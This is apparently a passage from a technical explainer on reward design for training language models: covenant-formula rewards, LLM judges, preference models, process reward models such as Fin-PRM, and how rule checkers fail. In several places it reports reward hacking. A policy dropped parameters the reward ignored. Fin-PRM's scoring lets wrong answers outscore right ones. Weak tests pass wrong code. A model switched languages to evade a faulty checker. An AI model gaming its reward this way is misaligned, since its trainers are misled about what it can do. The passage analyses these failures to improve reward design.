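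The judge's reward differs from the graded solver reward in two ways: it has only two values, and it comes from reading the formula instead of running it. The all-or-nothing solver run tests the first difference. Its reward was as coarse as the judge's, and more of its groups had uniform rewards, so only 15.6 per cent of its training steps carried a learning signal, compared with 24.1 per cent under the graded reward. It still reached the same accuracy as the graded run, so coarseness does not explain the judge's deficit. The remaining difference is which formulas each grader rewarded. Hall and Eiers attribute the gap to small errors, such as a wrong threshold, that show up only when the solver runs the formula at the limit. If a judge accepts both "<" and "≤", the two formulas earn the same reward and GRPO cannot reinforce the right one over the other.

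They do not report how often their judge made this kind of mistake, but a related experiment suggests it is common. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, had models translate programming problems into formal specifications and then ran them on test cases. GPT-5.3-Codex, judging its own work, accepted 49 of 191 specifications that the test cases had shown to be wrong. A model may overlook its own errors more readily than another's, so the rate for Claude judging a small Qwen model could be lower.

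The solver's reward also depended on a language model, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both the judge and the teacher that listed the limits. The experiment therefore compared using one model to list the limits in each clause once before training with using it to grade thousands of formulas during training. Listing limits is a narrower task, and the researchers could check the numbers against the text. They tried only one judge, and a prompt telling the judge to work through values on either side of the limit might have narrowed the gap.

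### How good the trained models are

The other two small models given the same training reached 96.8 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) and 92.6 per cent (Mistral-7B). Llama gained 62 points from reinforcement learning, largely by learning to write valid formulas. After distillation, 82 of its 143 formulas were unusable, mostly because of missing brackets, and after reinforcement learning, only one was.

The best open model that answered directly, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 88.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 97.0 per cent of all questions right, though it had helped to write the reference answers. A lender that can send its data to a leading model would therefore gain little accuracy from a small model that writes formulas, but it would gain a rule that it can inspect and reuse, including as a check on the larger model. The 7-billion-parameter model's formulas flagged 95.6 per cent of Claude's errors and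 5.7 per cent of its correct answers. Because Claude makes so few errors, about two in three of those flags would be false alarms.

The training reward tracked benchmark accuracy well early in training but poorly later. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.88 across 45 saved versions of the three models, but only 0.40 among the versions that had already begun reinforcement learning, because the reward levelled off near 0.93. A developer could use the reward to check that training was working, but not to choose between two strong models.

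### A run without the parameter check

In an earlier run, the solver reward accepted any parameter list and left the reporting date free during the tests. A formula could therefore receive the full reward without mentioning the date, and 48 of the 143 formulas in the final test left it out. Another 7 did not parse. Accuracy fell to 58.4 per cent, below the 85.8 per cent from distillation alone.

Most of these formulas still contained roughly the right rule. When Hall and Eiers allowed missing parameters, the run scored 91.3 per cent and distillation scored 90.0. The policy had stopped including parameters that the software needed but the reward did not check. The run also used all 1,000 clauses instead of the filtered 828, so the missing checks may not explain the whole difference.

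### Passing tests and proof of equivalence

A test checks whether a formula gives the right answer on one certificate, while a proof of equivalence shows that two formulas give the same answer on every possible certificate. Z3 searches for a certificate on which the formulas differ, among all positive figures, all dates from 1990 to 2030 and all combinations of events. If it establishes that none exists, the formulas are equivalent. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample. For "debt < 3.0 × earnings" and "debt ≤ 3.0 × earnings", it could return debt of 300 and earnings of 100.

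Over three training runs, 397 formulas gave correct answers to every benchmark question about their clause. Z3 proved that 50 of them, or 12.6 per cent, were not equivalent to the reference formula. Of these, 47 applied a covenant before it took effect. No certificate in the benchmark was dated that early, and the training reward also tested each limit only at dates when it applied. The practical harm is probably small, because a lender has little reason to check a covenant that is not yet in force. A formula that left out a later change in the limit would be much more dangerous, but the benchmark tests for that.

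Better tests would have found nearly all these errors. Hall and Eiers took 71 formulas that Z3 had proved different from their references and tested each on 1,000 random certificates, with dates spread from 1990 to 2030. The tests detected the difference in all but two formulas.

The gap between tests and proof is wider for software. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) found counterexamples for about a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 code changes that had passed every hidden test. In *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), only 63.2 per cent of the formal specifications that passed a set of tests could be proved equivalent to the reference. The true share may be higher, because failing to prove that a complicated specification is equivalent does not show that it differs. Covenant formulas are simple enough for Z3 to produce an actual counterexample when two of them differ.

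The training clauses had no reference formulas, so the reward could not depend on equivalence to a reference. Hall and Eiers check whether formulas are equivalent in their third stage, after training, to decide which ones a lender can rely on without review. Two models from separate training runs each write a formula for a new clause. If Z3 proves the formulas equivalent, the software uses them. If not, an analyst receives the clause and a counterexample. Two runs of the Qwen model agreed on 132 of the 143 clauses, and accuracy was 98.4 per cent on those and 38.4 per cent on the other 11.

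An agreed formula can still be wrong. Of the 132 agreed formulas, 19 differed from the reference, and 16 of those differed only on or before the day a limit took effect. Models from different families agreed on fewer clauses (78 to 79 per cent), but when they agreed, they were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

### How far the result carries

CovenantBench's reference answers come from models too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B each extracted the limits from every test clause, and Hall and Eiers kept only the clauses on which the two agreed exactly. No lawyer or credit analyst checked the result, so any misreading the models shared became a reference answer. The benchmark also leaves out the clauses on which they disagreed, which were probably harder. Among the clauses that remain, accuracy was lower on the 27 with date schedules or conditions (88.8 per cent) than on the rest (96.3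 per cent). Claude's several roles may also favour the solver's reward, because that reward trained the policy on limits that Claude had extracted in much the same way as the reference answers.

The certificates are artificial and state each defined term as a single amount, so the benchmark does not test how to interpret the definitions. In a real agreement, the definition of EBITDA can run to pages of permitted adjustments, and borrower and lender may disagree about whether a restructuring cost qualifies.

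Most of the agreements date from 1996 to 2008, and lending has changed since. *Losing Control* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2019) found that US lenders had loosened financial covenants over 20 years and that the annual share of public companies reporting a violation had fallen by nearly 70 per cent. *The Lost Promise of Private Ordering* (Hwang, Nili and McClane, 2024) describes covenants becoming fewer and thinner as "covenant-lite" loans spread. Many of the breaches that Noto reports are at small private borrowers, whose agreements may not resemble those that public companies filed decades ago.

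This does not undermine the benchmark's ranking of the rewards, because all three models faced the same questions, but it does limit what we can infer from the 94.8 per cent about a lender's daily work.

### Other rules with stated limits

The method needs a rule that contains its own threshold, and figures to compare with that threshold. Hall and Eiers suggest applying it to regulatory ratios, concentration limits and fund investment mandates, though they have not tried any of these.

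The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* (2019), part of the international standard for banks, limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25 per cent of its Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality part of its capital. The limit is 15 per cent between two of the largest global banks. The same 2 per cent margin would give tests at 24.5, 25 and 25.5 per cent, and at 14.7, 15 and 15.3 per cent for the lower limit. A separate chapter explains how to measure an exposure, so, as with EBITDA, much of the difficulty is in calculating the figure that enters the formula.

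EU rules for retail investment funds have the same form. *Article 55*, in the online rulebook of the European Securities and Markets Authority, allows a fund to put at most 10 per cent of its assets into any one other fund, and member states may raise the limit to 20 per cent. Limits on shares are more complicated. *Our conviction cap campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes the version for actively managed UK funds, in which no holding may exceed 10 per cent and the holdings above 5 per cent may not exceed 40 per cent in total. A formula for the second limit has to select which holdings to add up, so it needs a parameter for every holding instead of a short list of reported figures.

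Other clauses in the same loan agreement may have no number to test. Many agreements let the lender act after a "material adverse change" in the borrower's business, and no ratio defines when a change becomes material. For legal rules in general, *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes taking test cases from legal commentary and worked examples. Someone has to find or write those cases for each rule, and the reward can cover only the situations the cases describe.

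## Learned reward models and judges: how they are built and what they add

To train a language model on clauses such as "material adverse change", a developer has to use another model as the grader. The term "reward model" covers several kinds of grader, which are trained on different data and take different inputs.

| Grader | What it learns from | What it sees | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
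| Preference model | Pairs of answers to one prompt, with the better answer marked | The prompt and one answer | A single score with no fixed scale |
| Judge | Nothing beyond its general training; it follows instructions | The prompt, one or more answers, and whatever else the developer includes | A written verdict or grade |
| Reference grader | Answers labelled as matching or not matching a reference answer | The question, the reference answer and the rollout | Yes or no, or the probability of yes |
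| Process reward model | Reasoning steps labelled good or bad | The question and the reasoning so far | A score for each step |

Often a large judge produces the labels, and a smaller model learns to reproduce its verdicts at a lower cost.

### Preference models

A preference model starts as an ordinary language model. The developer adds a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. Training then adjusts the model so that the answers people preferred get higher numbers than the ones they rejected.

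The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. It gives each answer a positive strength, and the chance that a labeller prefers the first answer is its share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is e^r, where r is the answer's score, then

P(first preferred) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose the model scores two credit memos 1.2 and 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69 per cent chance that a labeller prefers the first memo. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller chose the first memo, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller chose the second, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training changes the scores by more than twice as much.

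The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same results as 1.2 and 0.4. A score of 1.2 therefore does not show that a memo is good enough to send to a credit committee, since it may be the better of two bad memos. This is not a problem for GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score anyway.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can turn tiny differences in score into large advantages. If four equally good memos score 1.19, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.21, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A preference model almost never gives every rollout in a group the same score, but when the rollouts are about equally good, the policy learns from noise.

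Collecting the comparisons is the expensive part. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences, its labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, so OpenAI kept them together in one training batch to stop the model from overfitting. A pair also doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Meta added a margin to the loss for Llama 2 so that clear preferences would count for more, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

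### Preference scores and correctness checks on the same prompts

Studies of preference models usually train on conversations, while studies of verifiable rewards usually train on mathematics, so a difference in results could come from the prompts or from the reward. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with no previous instruction training, on 5,000 prompts at a time, with the same PPO settings. The prompts included competition mathematics, web questions with reference answers (mostly science, with some business and economics), and open-ended chat. The preference model had 8 billion parameters and was not given the reference answers.

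| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | MBPP (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule check | 79.8 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Reference grader | 77.6 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Preference model | 78.6 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
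| Chat | Preference model | 79.2 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of reward made little difference when models were trained on mathematics prompts, even to their conversational ability. Two answers to a competition problem differ mainly in whether they are right, so a preference model has little else to reward. Answers to web questions also vary in how clearly they explain, and training on those questions with the preference model added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. By the same logic, a preference model should add little on questions about operating margins and more on credit memos, though Yin and colleagues tested neither.

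Training with the rule check still gave slightly better results on the hardest problems. On three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model trained with it on mathematics prompts scored 14.3 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the model trained with the preference model and 7.7 per cent before training.

Surprisingly, a reward model that never checks answers can teach mathematics almost as well as one that does. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because a strong preference model has learned something about correctness. Another likely reason is that the base model already had abilities that almost any sensible reward would bring out. Training on mathematics alone raised its score on HumanEval, a coding test, by 24 points.

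The conversation scores also call for some caution, because a language model graded both benchmarks and may give high scores to the same kinds of answers as the preference model. But length and formatting do not explain the gap, because on a version of Arena-Hard that controls for both, the model trained on chat still led the one trained on mathematics with a rule check by 77.0 to 62.8.

A developer can also combine the rewards. In one run, half the prompts were mathematics, scored by a rule check, and half were chat, scored by a preference model. The MATH500 score rose to 81.0, the best of any run, and the AlpacaEval 2 score was 46.5. Preference scores have no fixed scale, so the researchers had to divide them by 20 to bring them near the rule check's 0 and 1.

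### Judges

A judge needs a prompt instead of training data. With an early and much-copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge reads a question and two answers and decides which is better. The prompt lists qualities to consider, such as accuracy and depth, and instructs the judge to ignore the answers' order and length and to write a short explanation before its verdict. A bank that changes its policy on credit memos can edit such a prompt in minutes, but it would need new comparisons to retrain a preference model.

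A judge is slower than a trained reward model because it writes text for every answer it grades, which can take as much compute as generating the rollout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that judges also tended to be less accurate than trained reward models on the benchmarks built to test reward models.

Training can improve a judge while keeping its ability to reason before it grades. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a study from Meta, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used verifiable rewards to train a language model as a judge, then had it compare a policy's rollouts with one another. As a source of reward, the trained judge outperformed prompted judges, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. It also outperformed preference models and rule checks on mathematics and physics problems and on instructions with no single right answer.

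Another option is to train a preference model on a judge's grades, as *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did for Chinese law. A judge graded answers from several models on whether they covered the right parties, facts, statutes and decision. Many answers tied, which would have given GRPO little to learn from. The researchers therefore paired higher-graded answers with lower-graded ones and used the pairs to train a Bradley-Terry model, which gives a continuous score. They built two more models the same way, for legal reasoning and writing style. The style grades came from a program that compared each answer's vocabulary and sentence structure with those of real judicial documents.

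The preference model sometimes improved on the grades it was trained on. When it chose the best of five models' answers to five kinds of legal task, its choices averaged 66.3, compared with 60.3 when the original grades were used to choose and 49.6 for the five models' average answer. A general-purpose preference model scored 68.0, so specialising in law does not explain the improvement on this test. Cai and colleagues also used their models as rewards in GRPO, without reference answers. They report gains on all three qualities and better results than with rule-based rewards for the final answer.

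### What a reference answer adds

A grader without a reference answer has to work out whether an answer is right, which can be as hard as answering the question. With a reference answer, it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one right and one wrong answer that people had labelled. Qwen3-32B classified 95.8 per cent of the answers correctly with the reference answer in its prompt and 78.9 per cent without it. Ten of the eleven other models lost about 6 to 19 percentage points without the reference answer. Six preference models, which are never given a reference answer, ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only 62 to 78 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50.

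Giving a judge model the reference answer helps even where a rule could check the answer. On numerical answers, the popular rule checker math-verify was right 83.6 per cent of the time, while Qwen3-32B was right 97.6 per cent of the time.

### Crossing the Reward Bridge

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (March 2025), Su, Yu and colleagues tried to extend verifiable rewards beyond mathematics and code, the focus of most work at the time. They translated two sets of Chinese exam questions into English, one with 773,000 school mathematics questions and the other with 638,000 college questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law, economics and management. The college questions were originally multiple choice, so the researchers removed the wrong options to make the policy produce the answer itself.

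Only 60.3 per cent of the mathematics questions, and 45.4 per cent of questions across the college subjects, had a single-number reference answer that a rule could check. The mathematics answers averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on school level, compared with one word in the arithmetic set GSM8K. They were longer because many included explanations or covered several sub-questions.

Su and colleagues first used a 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as a judge. Given the question, the reference answer and the last line of the rollout, it output yes or no. An untrained 7-billion-parameter judge needed less compute but gave a worse policy, which scored 58.8 per cent in mathematics, compared with 62.7 with the large judge. So they trained the small model to imitate the large one. They ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with the large judge as the reward, then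 fine-tuned the small model on all 160,000 rollouts and verdicts. Because the policy improved during the run, these rollouts varied in quality and format, much like those the small model would later grade. A policy trained with this 7B grader as the reward scored 62.5 per cent, almost the same as with the large judge.

The grader can give a yes-or-no reward or what the paper calls a soft reward, which is in effect the probability it assigns to "yes". A yes with 80 per cent confidence earns 0.8 instead of 1, and a no with 90 per cent confidence earns 0.1 instead of 0. Four rollouts that all fail can therefore earn different rewards, and the policy moves towards the one to which the grader assigned the highest probability of "yes".

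The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each set. The table gives the model's accuracy after training with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same prompt. Before training, the model scored 43.4% in mathematics and 15.0% across the college subjects.

| Field | Rule check | 7B grader, yes or no | 7B grader, soft reward |
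|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 58.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| Science and engineering, including chemistry | 28.2 | 29.3 | 31.0 |
| Social sciences, including psychology, economics and education | 27.9 | 29.0 | 32.0 |
| Humanities | 27.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Applied sciences, including medicine | 22.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Unclassified | 24.5 | 25.6 | 27.0 |
| All college subjects | 26.3 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

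The grader beat the rule check in every field, but the paper gives no separate results for individual subjects such as economics or medicine. The soft reward made no difference in mathematics, where the grader's confidence was presumably high for most verdicts. Across the college subjects, the soft reward helped with two of the three algorithms tested and was no better, or slightly worse, with the third.

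More training widened the gap. As the number of questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000, the policy trained with the grader improved from 30.8 to 35.0 per cent on the college subjects, while the one trained with the rule check fell from 26.2 to 16.9 per cent. On two datasets not used to train the grader, policies trained with it also scored about 10 points higher than those trained with the rule check.

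However, the rule check in this comparison was weak, because it only tested whether the text of the reference answer appeared in the rollout. A correct answer will almost never repeat a 40-word reference word for word. A checker that handled units, rounding and answers in several parts would have made a fairer comparison. A second rule, which gave partial credit for shared words, did even worse (44.6 per cent in mathematics), probably because a correct answer with full working shares only a small fraction of its words with the reference.

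The test also favoured the 7B grader because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model used to train it, also judged the final answers. Any wrong answers that both models accepted would count as correct. The 72B model's judgements agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 in the college subjects (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The scores are therefore less likely to reflect a quirk of one model, but no people checked the grades.

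### After Crossing the Reward Bridge

Later work supports the main claim with better evidence. Aggarwal and colleagues tested math-verify, a much stronger rule checker than a text search, on graduate problems whose answers are equations, matrices or other mathematical objects. They collected 168 cases where math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer matched the reference, and human reviewers found o3 right in 94 per cent of them. Four small models trained on 248,000 such problems, with a strong language model comparing each answer with the reference, gained 7 to 18 points on a new benchmark.

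Other researchers have changed how the reward is calculated. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) replaces the separate grader with the policy itself, which measures how consistent its answer is with the reference answer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) extends the soft reward from two verdicts to a 20-point scale. A prompted model assigns a probability to each possible grade, and the reward is the average grade weighted by those probabilities.

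Developers now also combine several kinds of grader in one training run. In *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), a rule checks answers with one fixed form, and trained reference graders handle mathematics, logic and science answers that can take several forms. Software tests check code, and a Bradley-Terry model scores the results of open-ended searches.

### Fin-PRM, a process reward model for finance

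All these graders give one score to a whole answer. If an analyst chose the wrong discount rate in the second step of a valuation but did everything else correctly, a process reward model, which scores each step, should be able to mark down that step alone. Labels for the steps are hard to get. In *Fin-PRM*, a project led from Alibaba Cloud and Soochow University, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated them automatically.

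The questions came from CFLUE (Chinese Financial Language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with expert-written analyses. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reasoning trace for each question. The researchers removed very short traces and kept only questions that a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answered correctly when it reasoned first and incorrectly when it did not. This left 3,000 traces. To build a knowledge base, Qwen3-235B-A22B extracted financial terms, such as the price-to-book ratio, and their definitions from the experts' analyses.

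Each step then received three scores between 0 and 1:

- For importance, a model continued the reasoning from that step eight times, and the score is the share of continuations that reached the right answer.
- For quality, a judge graded the step's logic, correctness and progress towards the answer.
- For accuracy, the judge made two yes-or-no checks, one on whether the step led towards the known right answer and one on whether its facts agreed with the knowledge base. The score is the average of the two.

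A step counts as good if the weighted average of the three scores is above 0.5. A six-step trace needs 48 continuations and 18 calls to the judge, so labelling steps takes a lot of computation even without human annotators.

The whole trace (the "trajectory") gets a separate label, because a series of plausible steps can still end in a wrong answer. Its score is

correctness + 1.5 × knowledge coverage

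Correctness is 1 or 0, and coverage is the share of relevant financial concepts that the trace uses. A trace counts as good if its score is above 1.25. The researchers then trained one model to predict both the step labels and the trajectory label.

### Results with Fin-PRM as the reward

For reinforcement learning, Fin-PRM's overall score for a rollout is the average of its step scores plus its trajectory score. The reward gives equal weight to this score and to a rule check on the final answer:

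reward = 0.5 × correctness + 0.5 × Fin-PRM score

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained using GRPO with groups of six responses. It scored 70.5 per cent on CFLUE and 62.8 per cent on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company reports. The paper reports a gain of 3.3 points over rewarding the final answer alone, but it is unclear whether this refers to CFLUE, FinQA or both. If it refers to CFLUE, the model trained with the simpler reward scored about 67.2 per cent, up from 45.3 before training, so the rule-based check of the final answer would account for most of the improvement.

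Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained on mathematics, did worse than either Fin-PRM or the rule check when used as a training reward. All three policies improved at a similar pace for the first 60 training steps. Over the next 40, accuracy kept rising with Fin-PRM and the rule check but fell with the mathematics model.

The same mathematics model was almost as good as Fin-PRM at choosing data for supervised fine-tuning. Policies trained on 1,000 reasoning traces scored 56.5 per cent when the mathematics model chose the traces, 58.2 when Fin-PRM chose them and 43.8 when they were chosen at random. A reward model that can select well from a fixed set of answers may therefore still be a poor reward, because during reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing its answers to increase its reward. When the two models had to pick the best of 16 answers to a question, the mathematics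 model did worse than taking the most common answer, while Fin-PRM beat that method by more than 5 points.

### Problems in Fin-PRM's design

Under the formula for the trajectory label, a trace with a wrong answer can be labelled good. Even when correctness is 0, the score exceeds the threshold of 1.25 if coverage is above five sixths. For a question involving six financial concepts, a trace that uses all six but reaches the wrong answer scores 1.5 and is labelled good, while a trace that uses only one but reaches the right answer scores exactly 1.25 and is labelled bad. The weight of 1.5 on coverage was meant to penalise right answers with too little financial reasoning, but it also lets a trace make up for a wrong answer by using many financial terms. A weight of 1.25 or less would prevent this, because full coverage alone would not exceed the threshold. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that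 some of DeepSeek-R1's answers were wrong, but they do not report how many of those traces were labelled good.

The step labels have a similar weakness because the weighted average gives the most weight to the highest of the three scores. For example, a step has an importance of 0 if none of its eight continuations reaches the right answer. If the judge gives that step 0.8 for quality and it passes one of the two accuracy checks, the plain average of the three scores is 0.43, but the weighted average is 0.53 and the step counts as good.

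Importance can also be high for steps that contribute little, because once a trace contains the answer, nearly every continuation will get it right, whatever the latest step adds. In the paper's worked example, the question is which kind of bank business earns fees without appearing on the balance sheet. The trace identifies the answer, intermediary business, in its second step, which scores 0.769. The two highest scores, 0.839 and 0.837, go to the fifth and sixth steps, which refine and review that conclusion.

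The final reward can also put a wrong answer above a right one. If the step and trajectory scores each lie between 0 and 1, Fin-PRM's overall score can reach 2. It can then add up to 1 point to the reward, while a correct answer adds only 0.5. A wrong rollout that Fin-PRM scores at 1.6 gets a reward of 0.8, and a right one that it scores at 0.5 gets 0.75. A policy could learn to exploit this, which is a form of reward hacking. In its mathematics experiment, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* limits the effect of the model's score more tightly, by standardising it within each group of 16 rollouts and giving it a weight of 0.1. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, the score can rank the right answers among themselves but cannot lift a wrong one above them.

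Fin-PRM also makes less use of its step scores than its design suggests. It averages them into one number before GRPO calculates the advantage, so if a valuation goes wrong only at the discount rate, training still raises or lowers the probability of the good steps and the bad one together. The step scores do allow six wrong answers in a group to receive different rewards.

Fin-PRM therefore still relies partly on rule checks. Its importance scores, half of its accuracy scores and its trajectory labels all depend on the reference answer, its quality scores come from a judge, and half of the final reward is a rule check. The experiment compares a rule check with a rule check plus a learned score, and the paper does not report a run with Fin-PRM's score alone. Most of these labels could not be produced for a task with no reference answers, such as writing credit memos.

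Reference answers may reduce the number of step labels that developers need. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model on a limited set of labelled steps and many traces labelled only by whether the final answer was right. The model treats each stage of the reasoning as valid or invalid and learns how likely the reasoning is to pass from one state to the other, so a label on the final answer also gives information about the earlier steps. When used as a reward in reinforcement learning, the model improved results by an average of 2.1 per cent over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the family of mathematics models that Fin-PRM had also beaten.

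## How rule checks go wrong

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies exploit them, but rule checks also make systematic mistakes. The kind of mistake depends largely on what the check tests. Gupta and Joshi found that programs that match an answer to a reference err mostly by rejecting right answers, while software tests err mostly by accepting wrong ones.

### Right answers in an unexpected form

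A matching program recognises only the equivalences written into it, so exact text matching rejected "70 basis points" in the margin example. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often this happens. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets, collected answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label which answers matched the reference. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000.

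The researchers then tested three popular checkers on the answers of a strong reasoning model. More than 99 per cent of the answers that each checker accepted were right, but the checkers also rejected many right answers. Their average recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts, ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, and recall fell as low as 0.78 on the hardest set. On general science questions, their recalls were 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, so even the best checker rejected 42 of every 100 right answers. Financial answers come with dates, units and scale words, so a checker written for mathematics would probably do badly on them too.

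Recall was also lower for stronger models because they solve harder questions, which tend to have more complicated answers. A false negative rate measured before training may therefore understate the rate after the model improves.

A model can still learn from a checker that misses most correct answers. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on science questions with the checker that accepted only 47 per cent of correct answers. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 36.4 to 41.4 per cent. It reached 45.0 per cent when a language model re-examined the answers the checker had rejected.

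Some of these errors are easy to fix. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of the same set of rewritten correct answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of one configuration's failures on formats it should have handled.

### Wrong answers that pass weak tests

Software tests run a program on a few inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs passes, as did the covenant formulas that ignored a start date. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19 to 29 per cent, according to Gupta and Joshi. Extended tests can also reject correct programs. On another benchmark, MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3 per cent of a model's programs that an extended set rejected, but on inspection only about half of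 such programs were wrong.

The same dataset can contain both kinds of error. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of repairs to real software. In a random sample of 300 repairs that had passed during training, 87 were wrong, 97 right and 116 undetermined. On 142 tasks whose tests were too strict, 19.5 per cent of the failed repairs passed once the researchers removed the faulty parts of the tests.

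Studies disagree about how much damage weak tests do. When *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) added coding problems with weak tests to the training data, accuracy on new problems dropped suddenly midway through the run. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps against MBPP's original tests, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The tests' error rate alone cannot explain both outcomes, because it also matters whether the policy can learn to write incorrect programs that pass.

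### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose first that it can't, because the errors are random: they depend on whether an answer is right and on nothing else about it. Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. A wrong answer then earns a on average, and a right one earns 1 − b. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

a + (1 − a − b) × r

Every answer receives the first term, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. What remains is the true reward multiplied by

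J = 1 − a − b

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that decides by coin toss has J = 0. If J is negative, wrong answers get more reward on average than right ones.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, σ, which is √(q(1 − q)) if q is the share of rollouts that pass. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, after this division, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ.

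In the operating-margin example, one rollout in four was right. The table shows averages over many such groups for a perfect checker and two faulty ones that have the same J.

| Checker | a | b | J | q | σ | J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 2.31 |
| Rejects half the right answers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 1.51 |
| Accepts half the wrong answers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.484 | 1.03 |

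Both faulty checkers still give right answers a higher reward on average than wrong ones, so the policy improves, but more slowly. False positives slow learning more here because they spread rewards among the wrong answers, which increases σ. On a question that the policy gets right three times in four, false negatives would slow it more.

The theory predicts that wrong answers eventually disappear as long as J is positive, however noisy the checker is, but this can take a long time. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers late in training falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps. With random false negatives, it falls in proportion to 1/t, so halving the remaining errors requires a run twice as long instead of about 1.4 times as long. Real runs stop before wrong answers disappear, so a noisy checker can leave them with lower accuracy. In a coding experiment by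 Rad and colleagues, training with a checker with J = 0.3 gave a final score of 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the checker made no errors.

Other experiments mostly support the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, which makes J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. With 50 per cent reversed (J = 0), it learned nothing. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed (J = 0.4), so the theory leaves out some property of the model that affects the result.

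Few real checkers make random errors. A program that ignores units, for example, ignores them every time. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that randomly reversing the rewards of up to 15 per cent of groups lowered performance by less than two points. However, its experiments drew new errors every time a prompt came up, and the paper notes that they do not model persistent blind spots.

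### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A checker's systematic errors depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or wording, so a policy that can produce that property can change the checker's error rate. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which are easy to check exactly. They trained two small models for 500 steps with deliberately faulty checkers and also scored every rollout with the exact check.

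Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no right answer earned a reward. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. Training rewarded the model for avoiding the fault, and switching languages did not make its arithmetic worse.

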